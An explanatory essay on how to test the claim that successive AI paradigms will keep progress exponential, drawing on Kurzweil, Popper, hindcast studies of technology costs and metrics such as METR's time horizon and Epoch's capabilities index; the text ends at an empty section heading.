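# How to test the claim that new AI paradigms will keep progress exponential

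## What the claim says and why it cannot fail as usually stated

The stacked S-curve thesis is the claim that AI progress will stay exponential because new methods keep replacing old ones. People who hold it usually grant that each method levels off, but they expect another to take over each time, before the overall trend slows for long. A paradigm here is a way of improving AI that has its own source of gains and its own ceiling, such as scaling up pretraining (training ever larger models on ever more data) or training models to reason step by step. A successor is the paradigm whose gains take over when an earlier one's run out.

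People often respond to evidence that a current AI method is reaching its limits by claiming that new paradigms will keep progress exponential. As usually worded, no evidence could count against this claim, which weakens it as a response.

### Exponentials, S-curves and the logarithmic plot

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. An S-curve, or sigmoid or logistic curve, starts the same way but then levels off at a ceiling. In an epidemic, for example, infections multiply while almost everyone is susceptible, then slow down as fewer people are left to infect, and eventually stop.

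In the logistic formula, the growth rate at any moment equals the starting rate times the share of the ceiling still unused. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling therefore grows at 99% of the starting rate, and one at 50% grows at half the starting rate. The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two S-curves that start at the same value and growth rate.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
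|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

In year five the S-curve with the low ceiling is only 3% below the exponential. Someone with a 10% measurement error would see no difference until about year seven, and could not tell from the first five years whether the ceiling was a thousand, a million or absent. A good exponential fit to early data therefore gives little information about when growth will end.

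A logarithmic plot makes the comparison easier to see. Equal distances on its vertical axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. An exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. An S-curve starts as a straight line and then gradually flattens. Two S-curves in succession give a rise, a flat stretch and another rise. If the newer method starts producing gains before the older one has flattened, the flat stretch shrinks to a slight bend, and the combined curve looks like one straight line.

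### The thesis in its holders' words

The best-known version of the claim is about computing in general and long predates the current AI boom. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that a method delivers exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and that a new method then lets the growth continue: "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace." His main evidence was a plot of computing speed per $1,000 for 49 twentieth-century machines. The plot covers five paradigms (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) and therefore four transitions.

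Kurzweil claimed that growth was faster than exponential. His points curved upward even on a logarithmic plot, as the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year when he wrote. He expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on flat chips, to end by 2019, and he named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth paradigm.

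Kurzweil also explained why one paradigm gives way to the next: engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and success attracts more money. His 2004 restatement, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, adds that research funding shifts to the next paradigm while the current one matures, so the successor is generally in use in some niche before it is needed. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, around 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. If that pattern is general, long waits should be rare. But Kurzweil says only that it "generally" holds, and he sets no date by which a successor must arrive.

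Some of Kurzweil's forecasts had dates. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. A forecast like this can fail without refuting the law behind it, because a shortfall in 2023 would show only that he had misjudged the rate.

Scott Alexander applied the idea to AI in May 2026, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to sceptics who think that large language models cannot reach human-level generality without a new paradigm, and who conclude that human-level AI must be far off. Alexander accepted the premise for the sake of argument but rejected the conclusion. Apart from some estimates of how long a very large breakthrough takes to arrive, his case rests on how AI companies behave. He argues that they have no reason to gamble on anything else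 while scaling works. If it stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" in which they try the proposals they already have. He then expects one of those proposals to succeed and scaling to resume where it stopped, "going at the same rate".

That is much closer to a testable claim than Kurzweil's law because it includes a rate and a rough limit on the delay. It still lacks a measure of progress, and "a few months" could mean three or eleven.

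### The missing deadline

A series of S-curves can have flat stretches of any length between them. Suppose one method raises some measure from 1 to 1,000 in ten years, and a later method raises it from 1,000 to 1,000,000 in another ten. If the later method takes over at once, the measure doubles about once a year on average. The average doubling time rises to about fifteen months with five flat years in between, two years with twenty, and five years with eighty. In all four cases, progress follows two S-curves and a new paradigm replaces the old one.

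Sceptics often cite the "AI winters", slumps in AI research that historians usually date to about 1974–80 and 1987–2000. Believers can reply that the winters are hard to see in a graph of how well computers played chess. Both may be right, because progress can stall on one measure but not another, and each side can pick its own measure if the claim doesn't specify one.

Airspeed is a harder case for the claim that every paradigm has a successor. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of technology, each replacing the previous one when that one reached its limits. The final generation topped out at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better, and the record still stands. This does not refute the claim, because someone may yet build a faster aircraft.

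"Every paradigm has a successor" cannot be refuted because it means that for every paradigm p, there is some paradigm s that takes over from it. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called sentences of this form "all-and-some" statements. His *Between Analytic and Empirical* discusses the example "every substance is soluble in some solvent". Each substance that dissolves confirms the claim, but no finite number of failures to dissolve can refute it, since the right solvent may still be found.

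Watkins also showed the way out. An all-and-some statement becomes empirical when it leads to claims about a definite region that somebody can search. His example was a man looking for a cure for a disease. "A cure exists" survives any number of disappointments, whereas "three years of hard research will find a cure" can turn out false. The same repair works here:

- *Untestable:* for every paradigm p, there is some successor s.
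- *Testable:* for every paradigm p, once growth on metric M falls below slope r, some successor brings it back to r within g months.

A single stall that lasts longer than g months refutes the second sentence. A recovery within g months supports it for that stall but doesn't show that the next one will also be short. If growth never stalls, the sentence is untested, because the smooth curve may come from one method with a very high limit.

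The form of such a claim does not by itself make it irrefutable. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, found a counterexample in economics. "For every consumer there is a continuous function that represents his preferences" is an all-and-some statement with no limits of time or place. Yet a consumer refutes it if he strictly prefers A to B but likes B at least as well as C and C at least as well as A, because no function can assign numbers to A, B and C that match those preferences.

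The exception does not apply to the stacked S-curve thesis. Mongin's statement is about a function, a theoretical object whose existence would restrict the choices anyone could observe. A successor paradigm is more like a solvent, a thing in the world that people either have found or have not found yet. Adding a limit of time, place or number makes claims of that kind testable.

### Laws, trends and conditions

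Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, described a similar pattern in *Science* (Popper, 1957), where he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a calculable amount, and observations during the 1919 eclipse could have shown this to be wrong. Followers of Freud or Adler, however, could explain any human behaviour Popper could think of. Their admirers saw this as a strength, but Popper considered it a weakness because he thought a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and the more it forbids, the better. He therefore demanded that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

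He did not think untestable ideas were worthless. He pointed out that many scientific theories began as myths that people later developed into something testable. So his criterion gives no reason to call the stacked S-curve thesis false. It does imply that a list of past handovers, however long, is weak support for the thesis until someone has said what would have counted as a failure.

Popper's other complaint, that people habitually mistake trends for laws, applies more directly to technology forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished a law, which holds universally, from a trend, which is a particular historical fact and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Technical progress was one of his examples of a trend mistaken for a law. In a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism*, reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake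 of Historicism*, he called belief in unconditional or "absolute" trends the central mistake of those who claim to have found laws of history. His remedy was to "try to imagine conditions under which the trend in question would disappear".

The assumptions behind forecasts of AI progress are not hard to identify. Alexander's forecast assumes that companies have a stock of untried ideas, that at least one of them works, and that there is enough computing power to scale it up quickly. Kurzweil's assumes that research money moves to the next paradigm early. Any of these assumptions could fail. The airspeed record, for example, stopped rising after funding lapsed. A careful proponent would state these assumptions and make the forecast conditional on them.

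Popper went further and argued that no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know, since it would then know it already. A new paradigm is future knowledge of this kind. Taken strictly, the argument counts against forecasts of what the next paradigm will be, such as Kurzweil's bet on three-dimensional circuits. It has less force against a forecast that some new paradigm will arrive within a given time. Insurers can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones, but they base their estimates on thousands of houses, and AI has changed paradigms only a handful of times.

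Popper also faces a standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Imre Lakatos. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the position of Neptune and then found the planet there. Lakatos argued that if they had seen nothing, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an undiscovered asteroid belt and kept the theory. Similarly, if no successor paradigm appears by a deadline, someone can always blame a chip shortage or a badly designed benchmark. The parties therefore have to set a deadline and also agree beforehand on which excuses they will accept.

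### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that new paradigms will keep progress exponential may mean any of three things, which differ in what they would rule out.

The weakest reading of the claim is that a new paradigm will eventually follow the current one. No finite period of observation could refute this, because even a century without progress would be compatible with it.

A stronger reading is that progress keeps its average rate. Suppose a measure is predicted to double every year for ten years, from 1 to 1,024. On this reading, it can stay at 16 from year four to year seven if it then quadruples every year and reaches 1,024 in year ten. A value below 1,024 in year ten would refute the claim, but only if the claim sets that year as its end date. Otherwise, a believer can always say that progress will catch up later. Kurzweil's "continuing exponential" seems to fit this reading,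 since he pointed out the levelling off and renewed acceleration in some of his own charts.

The strongest of the three readings is that the rate holds with no visible break. A value of 16 in both year four and year five would refute it. This reading is also the easiest to test, although whether a break is visible depends on how often and how accurately people measure. For example, yearly data will not show a two-month pause.

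Alexander's prediction doesn't exactly match any of these readings. If growth stops for six months and then resumes from the same point at the same rate, the measure stays half a year behind its old trend. In the example, it would reach about 724 in year ten instead of 1,024, which fails the average-rate reading, and the pause itself fails the no-break reading. His prediction adds a deadline and a rate to the weakest reading. That is probably the fairest version to test, since it allows a short stall but rules out a long one.

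People who expect the curve to flatten also need to say when. "Every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve" is true of any process with finite resources, but further growth cannot refute it because it doesn't specify whether the curve will bend next year or in 2060. Alexander gives examples of forecasters who did predict when a trend would level off and were too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. He also cites a Wharton team's early-2026 S-curve for AI capabilities, which the next model release exceeded.

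A sceptic can make the flattening claim testable in the same way, by predicting that growth will drop below a stated rate before a stated date and stay below it for more than a stated number of months. One test could then settle the disagreement, provided both sides agree on three criteria before the data come in: the metric for progress, the required slope (the lowest growth rate that still counts as keeping up), and the longest permitted gap between a stall and the return to that slope.

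## Why curves joined after the fact are weak evidence

Post-hoc stitching means choosing, after the data are in, which curves, metrics and dates to join into one exponential. It can produce a smooth line whether or not new paradigms reliably arrive on time. Supporters of the stacked S-curve thesis might cite computing as evidence, on the grounds that it went through five paradigms in a century and its growth never paused for long. But that curve was also drawn after the fact, by people who could choose what to put on it.

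### The choices behind Kurzweil's chart

Anyone who draws a joined curve makes at least four choices:

- *Which technologies to include.* Computing kept improving and airspeed did not. A chart of computing alone can only contain handovers that worked.
- *Which metric to plot.* Speed, speed per dollar, speed per watt and transistors per chip can all slow down at different times.
- *Where each paradigm starts and ends.* A paradigm can date from its invention, its first product or the year it overtook its predecessor. An early start date makes the wait for a successor look short.
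- *Which models count as the frontier.* A line through record-holders can never fall, whereas a line through typical machines can.

If each of the four choices has three reasonable options, there are 81 possible curves, and the reader usually sees one. The trend line that the AI evaluation group METR draws through models of different generations involves the same choices.

Even taken as drawn, Kurzweil's chart of computing speed per $1,000 contains only four handovers from one paradigm to the next. If each successor had only a 50% chance of arriving on time, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that all four did. Among sixteen technologies with four handovers each, one would on average have a perfect record by luck, and people would be most likely to chart that one.

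In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis criticized the exponential curve that Kurzweil had fitted to the US economy in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil relied on r², a measure of correlation, which was close to its maximum of 1. Modis pointed out that two straight lines correlate perfectly even if one is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical. He compared the fits by chi-squared, a measure of total error, and got 1,112 for an S-curve and 3,250 for the exponential. Some of the S-curve's advantage is automatic because it has an extra adjustable number, its ceiling.

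Modis also argued that a series of small S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, in three waves. He thinks observers can tell how far along the larger curve is by the length of the smaller ones, which are longest in the middle of the larger curve and shorter at both ends.

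This method leaves sceptics as much freedom as Kurzweil had. In Modis's table, a cycle 30% as long as the longest one fits a process at either 12.8% or 87.2% of its ceiling. To choose between them, the observer first has to decide whether the longest cycle is already over. For Microsoft Windows, Modis decided that the longest cycle was Windows XP and that it was over, and he concluded that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted.

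His own forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted an S-curve to US deaths from AIDS up to 1988 and put the ceiling at 2.3% of all deaths. Deaths followed his curve until about 1995 and then declined, which he attributed to better medication. He also expected internet use to level off at 72% of people in the US, at not much above 67% in the EU and, for the next decade or so, at 33% in the rest of the world. Internet use has since passed all three levels.

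In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil wrote that Modis had attacked a claim Kurzweil had never made. He agreed that single paradigms follow S-curves, but said his law covers only the basic measures of information technology, meaning its capacity and what a given sum buys. The economy is not an information technology, and the numbers of internet users or of transistors on a chip are not basic measures. For computing, the right measure is calculations per second per constant dollar, which had shown no slowdown up to 2008.

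He may be right about what he meant. But an outsider can't tell whether he excluded a series because it never belonged to the thesis or because it slowed down. A list of the basic measures, published before the data came in, would have settled that.

Kurzweil's defence is stronger for computing itself. He had already charted speed per dollar in 2001, so the points from 2001 to 2008 test his choice of metric. But they don't test the claim about successors, because by his own account the paradigm of integrated circuits was still running. He wrote that the next one, three-dimensional chips, was "now underway".

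*Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, shows how loosely a technology can be called "underway". Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he later insisted that they were. Rennie called them a niche product, citing a 2008 market survey that expected them to reach only about 25% of the memory market, and 6% of the rest of the semiconductor market, by 2015. Kurzweil graded his 108 predictions for 2009 himself and counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Rennie complained that most of the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". Equally loose standards would hide any gap between paradigms, because some niche product nearly always exists when an old method stalls.

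### Why the past looks predictable

People also overrate how predictable a finished sequence was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes three experiments on this. In the first, Israeli students read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read that a different one of these outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the information in the passage.

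Fischhoff made 24 comparisons between students who had read that an outcome happened and students who had not. In all 24, the students who had read it rated the outcome as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for a British victory, which they rated 57.2% likely, compared with 33.8% among the other students.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One set of students read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" and rated the relevance of this sentence on a seven-point scale. The rating was 4.28 when they were told no outcome, 5.78 when they read that the British had won and 4.11 when they read that the Gurkhas had won.

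In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know. In the third, students had to guess how others who hadn't been told the outcome had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. So people can't simply decide to set their knowledge aside.

Fischhoff's groups were small, usually about 20 students. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failed ones, which may be reports of the same Brazilian study. Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers that feature hindsight bias, with findings from labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. The existence of the effect is more certain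 than its size in Fischhoff's design.

It is easy to make the same mistake about the history of computing. Today the market for transistor radios looks like an obvious sign that transistors would replace vacuum tubes, but a forecaster in the late 1950s would have had to pick that sign out from many others, some of which pointed to technologies that are now forgotten. Learning that the replacement happened is a good reason to think such replacements somewhat more likely in general, as Fischhoff grants for events that recur, but not to think that people could have predicted this one.

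In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr gave the name HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to presenting such a discovery as a prediction. A researcher finds a pattern, makes up a hypothesis that fits it and then writes as if the hypothesis had come first. Readers then believe the hypothesis passed a test, although the data it was made to fit could not have refuted it.

HARKing can be deliberate, but the same problem arises without bad intent. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this in 2013 as a "garden of forking paths". An analyst may run only one analysis and have a good reason for each step, but different data would have given them equally good reasons for different steps. Suppose computing per dollar had slowed down and computing per watt had not. An analyst could then have sincerely argued that energy is the real limit on computers, and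 plotted computing per watt instead.

### How much luck the choices allow

Suppose progress has slowed, but each of five independent metrics has a 20% chance of keeping its old slope by luck. The chance that all five slow down is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who chooses the metric afterwards therefore has about a 67% chance of finding at least one that supports the false claim that progress has not slowed.

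AI metrics are correlated because most of the tests are run on the same models. If all five metrics always moved together, the chance would fall to 20%. If they behaved like two independent groups, it would be 36%. But when one correlated metric keeps its slope by luck, the others probably do too, so five rising lines may be little better evidence than one.

Choosing dates after the fact causes a similar problem. A structural break is a lasting change in a growth rate. To test for one, an analyst compares average growth before and after some date and calculates a statistic that increases with the size of the difference relative to the noise. If the analyst fixed the date beforehand, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of series with no break, so 3.84 is the usual threshold.

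If the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the largest statistic, roughly a third of series with no break will pass the 5% threshold for a date named in advance. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated stricter thresholds for this kind of search in 1993, and his corrected table from 2003 puts the 5% threshold at 8.68. A statistic of 6 would therefore count as a break at a date named in advance but not at a date picked from the data.

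The figure of 8.68 applies when only one quantity may change, here the average growth rate, and the analyst searches only the middle 70% of the data. The table also assumes a long series with no trend, so it suits growth rates, but a line fitted to the level of a metric over time needs a different table. With only a few dozen AI models to compare, 8.68 is a rough guide at best.

Sceptics and believers can both choose the date of a change after seeing the data. A sceptic does this by spotting a bend in a graph and announcing that progress slowed from that month. A believer does it by seeing growth speed up and then looking for a new method that came out at about that time.

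### When extrapolation beats stories about limits

The best counterargument is that simple extrapolation has often been more accurate than the forecasts of people who thought they knew why a trend had to end. The Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids gives two long-running examples, the United Nations birth-rate projections and the solar forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Both repeatedly predicted a levelling-off while the trends continued.

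This is plausibly because experts can list the obstacles they know about but not the solutions nobody has found yet. The trend already includes the effect of past solutions that earlier experts could not have listed either. On this view, someone who joins the curves doesn't need to explain each handover, and the smooth line is better evidence than any account of its parts.

The reply depends on which trends it covers. The essay presents its examples as a "Hall of Fame" of people who wrongly saw a trend level off, so they can't show how often such people are wrong. Other trends have not continued as people expected. Anyone who projected Spain's pre-2009 economic growth over the next ten years would have been far off. Stories can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of US nuclear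 power were too low by about a factor of three.

Solar power itself provides mixed evidence. Farmer and Lafond compared an International Energy Agency scenario, in which solar panels supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a simple extrapolation of solar growth, which reached 20% of all energy use by 2027. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The agency's scenario looks much too slow, since solar's share would little more than double in 26 years. The extrapolation was much too fast. Farmer and Lafond had warned that output is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

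These examples also fit the stacked S-curve thesis poorly. Most solar panels used crystalline silicon throughout the period, and fertility is not a technology. The forecasters went wrong because a single trend lasted longer than they expected. That is a good reason not to announce the end of a trend too early, but it is little evidence of what happens once a method has run out.

For people who don't understand what drives a trend, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. Counting AI's "scaling era" from 2019 gives another seven years, and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two (2 / (7 + 2)). Both estimates depend on the start date, which is again a choice. Counting from 2017, which the essay also mentions, lowers the chance to 18%. Counting from the first widely used reasoning models, in late 2024, raises it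 to 50%.

### Hindcasts on technologies chosen by rule

A better way to find out how often trends continue is to choose the technologies by a rule and forecast all of them. In a hindcast, researchers make a forecast from a past date using only the data available then, and compare it with what followed. They can do this for every year in every series, so the failures count along with the successes.

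Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, beer and a range of chemicals. They included a technology if its unit kept the same function over time and if they could find at least ten years of unbroken data on both its production and its price or cost. They then compared six formulas, including a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

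Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Across 37,745 forecast errors, forecasts were typically off by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. A forecast based on data up to 2009 put home solar power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11).

The most relevant formula here is the one that failed, which combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, which happens when a formula is flexible enough to fit random variation in past data. A curve joined from several S-curves is far more flexible, because each S-curve adds a ceiling, a speed and a date that can be adjusted.

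Agreement between the two successful laws is also a weak check. Production usually grew exponentially too, so both laws gave nearly the same forecasts. A later hindcast study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size.

Farmer and Lafond studied how far off a forecast of a technology's cost is likely to be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each forecast, they calculated the average yearly change over six years of data and extended it from the latest value. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead.

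In their simplest model, a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. The expected squared error (measured on a logarithmic scale) then grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the slope. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the slope from limited data, and it takes over at long range. With m = 5, the expression rises from 1.2 for one year ahead to 100 for twenty years ahead. Because this is the squared error, the typical miss grows about ninefold.

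The real errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that a shock in one year partly carries over into the next. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they had much less data at that range. They also found some trends that clearly changed, but the changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

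Extrapolation works reasonably well for the cost of many technologies over a decade or so, if the forecast comes with realistic error bars. This supports trusting trend lines, but the evidence has limits. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether its cost had clearly fallen. A forecaster at the time could not have done that, and the filter could remove a technology that improved for a while and then got worse. Nuclear power was among the 13 they dropped. The sample is also lopsided, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and about a fifth of the forecasts concern the cost of milk in the United States because that series is so long. However, giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much.

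More importantly, neither study tested whether successors arrive on time. Each series tracks the cost of one product, whatever method its makers use. Some of those methods surely changed, and the smooth trends suggest that such changes often caused no long delay. But the researchers did not mark when one method replaced another, so the data don't show how long the waits were. The series also can't show one product replacing another. The data on black-and-white televisions, for instance, have no link to colour sets.

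A hindcast of successors would need a different sample. Researchers would choose metrics by a rule, find every case in which growth fell below a set rate, and predict a recovery within a set number of months. They would then count both the recoveries and the cases in which growth never recovered. The sample would include computing, and also airspeed, which would count as a failure.

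## Choosing and freezing the metric

Hindcasts of technology costs can rely on a stable unit, since a dollar per kilowatt-hour means the same thing whichever solar panel produced the electricity. AI capability has no natural unit. People measure it with benchmarks that stop distinguishing between models as the models improve, and a new benchmark can give a different growth rate for the same models. The two sides in a test of the stacked S-curve thesis therefore have to agree in advance on both the metric and its version.

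The metric needs four properties:

- *No ceiling in the range tested.* A metric with a ceiling levels off even if AI does not.
- *The same meaning across paradigms.* It should measure what a system can do, however its developers built it. Loss on a fixed set of texts, for example, shows how well a model predicts the next word but misses much of what it gains from learning to reason.
- *A scorer without a stake.* Neither AI companies nor the people arguing over the thesis should run the tests or decide which results count.
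- *A known error.* If the error is larger than the slowdown that would count as a stall, the metric can't reveal one.

### Why a percentage score fails

A score that doubles every year can go from 10% to 80% in three years, but then it can't double again. The early-2026 essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines several charts on which Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, had fitted exponential curves to test scores. One chart showed GDPval, which measures how often AI's work beats that of human experts. The fitted curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March. It would have passed the maximum possible score of 100% around 21 April and reached 110% by the summer.

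A score out of 100 has to bend near the top even if the ability behind it keeps growing exponentially, so the essay goes too far in concluding that the scores are evidence of S-curves in AI itself. Sceptics and believers could always disagree about whether a bend came from a stall in progress or from the test.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI system can do, in human working time. METR starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between about a second and 30 hours. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times. METR relies on an expert's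 estimate for those.

The AI then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers METR estimates for each AI. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

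80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h at four hours and β at 1, an AI succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still four hours but the 80% horizon drops to 15 minutes. The two horizons are not independent evidence, because both come from the same curve. METR (2026) explained in a January post on the metric's limits that better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon by making the whole curve shallower.

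A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. An AI's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's web page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

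The horizon keeps its meaning across paradigms fairly well, because the time a human needs for a task doesn't depend on how the AI was built. METR, a non-profit, keeps about 85% of the tasks private, which makes them harder to train on. But it doesn't measure every model. In mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. Whoever runs the test has to state beforehand which releases count, because otherwise a missing measurement could be mistaken for a stall in progress.

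The time-horizon metric also covers only self-contained software tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to maths and programming puzzles, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to much shorter horizons on companies' internal work. These limits don't rule the metric out, but a verdict based on it would apply only to self-contained software tasks.

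The larger problem is saturation. The formula sets no limit on h, but METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The error used to be about a factor of two in each direction. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

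Such errors are easier to interpret when converted into time. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of two equals four months of progress. Researchers then can't tell a four-month pause from bad luck with the tasks using a single measurement. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the same rate. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a task suite that overstates one model's horizon tends to overstate the others' too.

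In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR acknowledged that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets around saturation by merging about 50 benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the ECI the test-takers are AI models, and each benchmark counts as one question:

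score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once.

Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new one only on a hard benchmark, and a third on both. The third model's scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the other two models can be compared. As models approach the maximum score on old benchmarks, harder ones can replace them, so the scale has no fixed maximum.

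The ECI's zero and units are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7, then 150 after rescaling the index. Only differences in points can be meaningful, so a rise from 100 to 150 is not a 50% improvement, and a doubling of the ECI means nothing.

On METR's chart, which has a logarithmic axis, a straight line means exponential growth in task length. The ECI has an ordinary axis, so a straight line means a constant number of points per year. To see what might be growing exponentially, rewrite the formula in terms of odds, the ratio of success to failure:

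score / (1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))

Each additional point of C multiplies the odds by the same factor. Suppose ten points triple a model's odds on some benchmark. A model that starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) rises to 75%, then 90%, then about 96% with each ten-point gain. Its score gains shrink from 25 percentage points to 15 to about 6, while the ECI gains stay equal and the odds grow exponentially.

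But people don't usually mean odds on a benchmark when they talk about AI progress. Calling a straight ECI line exponential growth in capability requires assuming that a fixed number of points always multiplies something useful by the same factor. The obvious candidate for that useful quantity is task length. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a similar model to METR's tasks and found that each additional unit of difficulty went with about 2.26 times as much human working time. The straight-line relationship accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. The assumption is therefore reasonable on average for METR's tasks, though a good overall fit can hide parts of the difficulty range where it fails.

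The size of a step on the ECI also depends on Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the data can show which model is better but not by how much. The mix of benchmarks matters too. The ECI started to rise faster around mid-2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared, but developers began to publish many more benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning at the same time. Some of the acceleration could come from tests that suit the new models better. This complicates a test of whether new paradigms keep up the pace, because a new paradigm is likely to lead to new benchmarks for whatever it does well.

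The simplest solution is to leave the word "exponential" out of any test that uses the ECI. The parties can require a certain number of points per year and name the version of the index and the benchmarks in it. That still tests whether successors restore the old pace, without anyone having to settle how much progress a point represents.

### How a new task suite moved the growth rate

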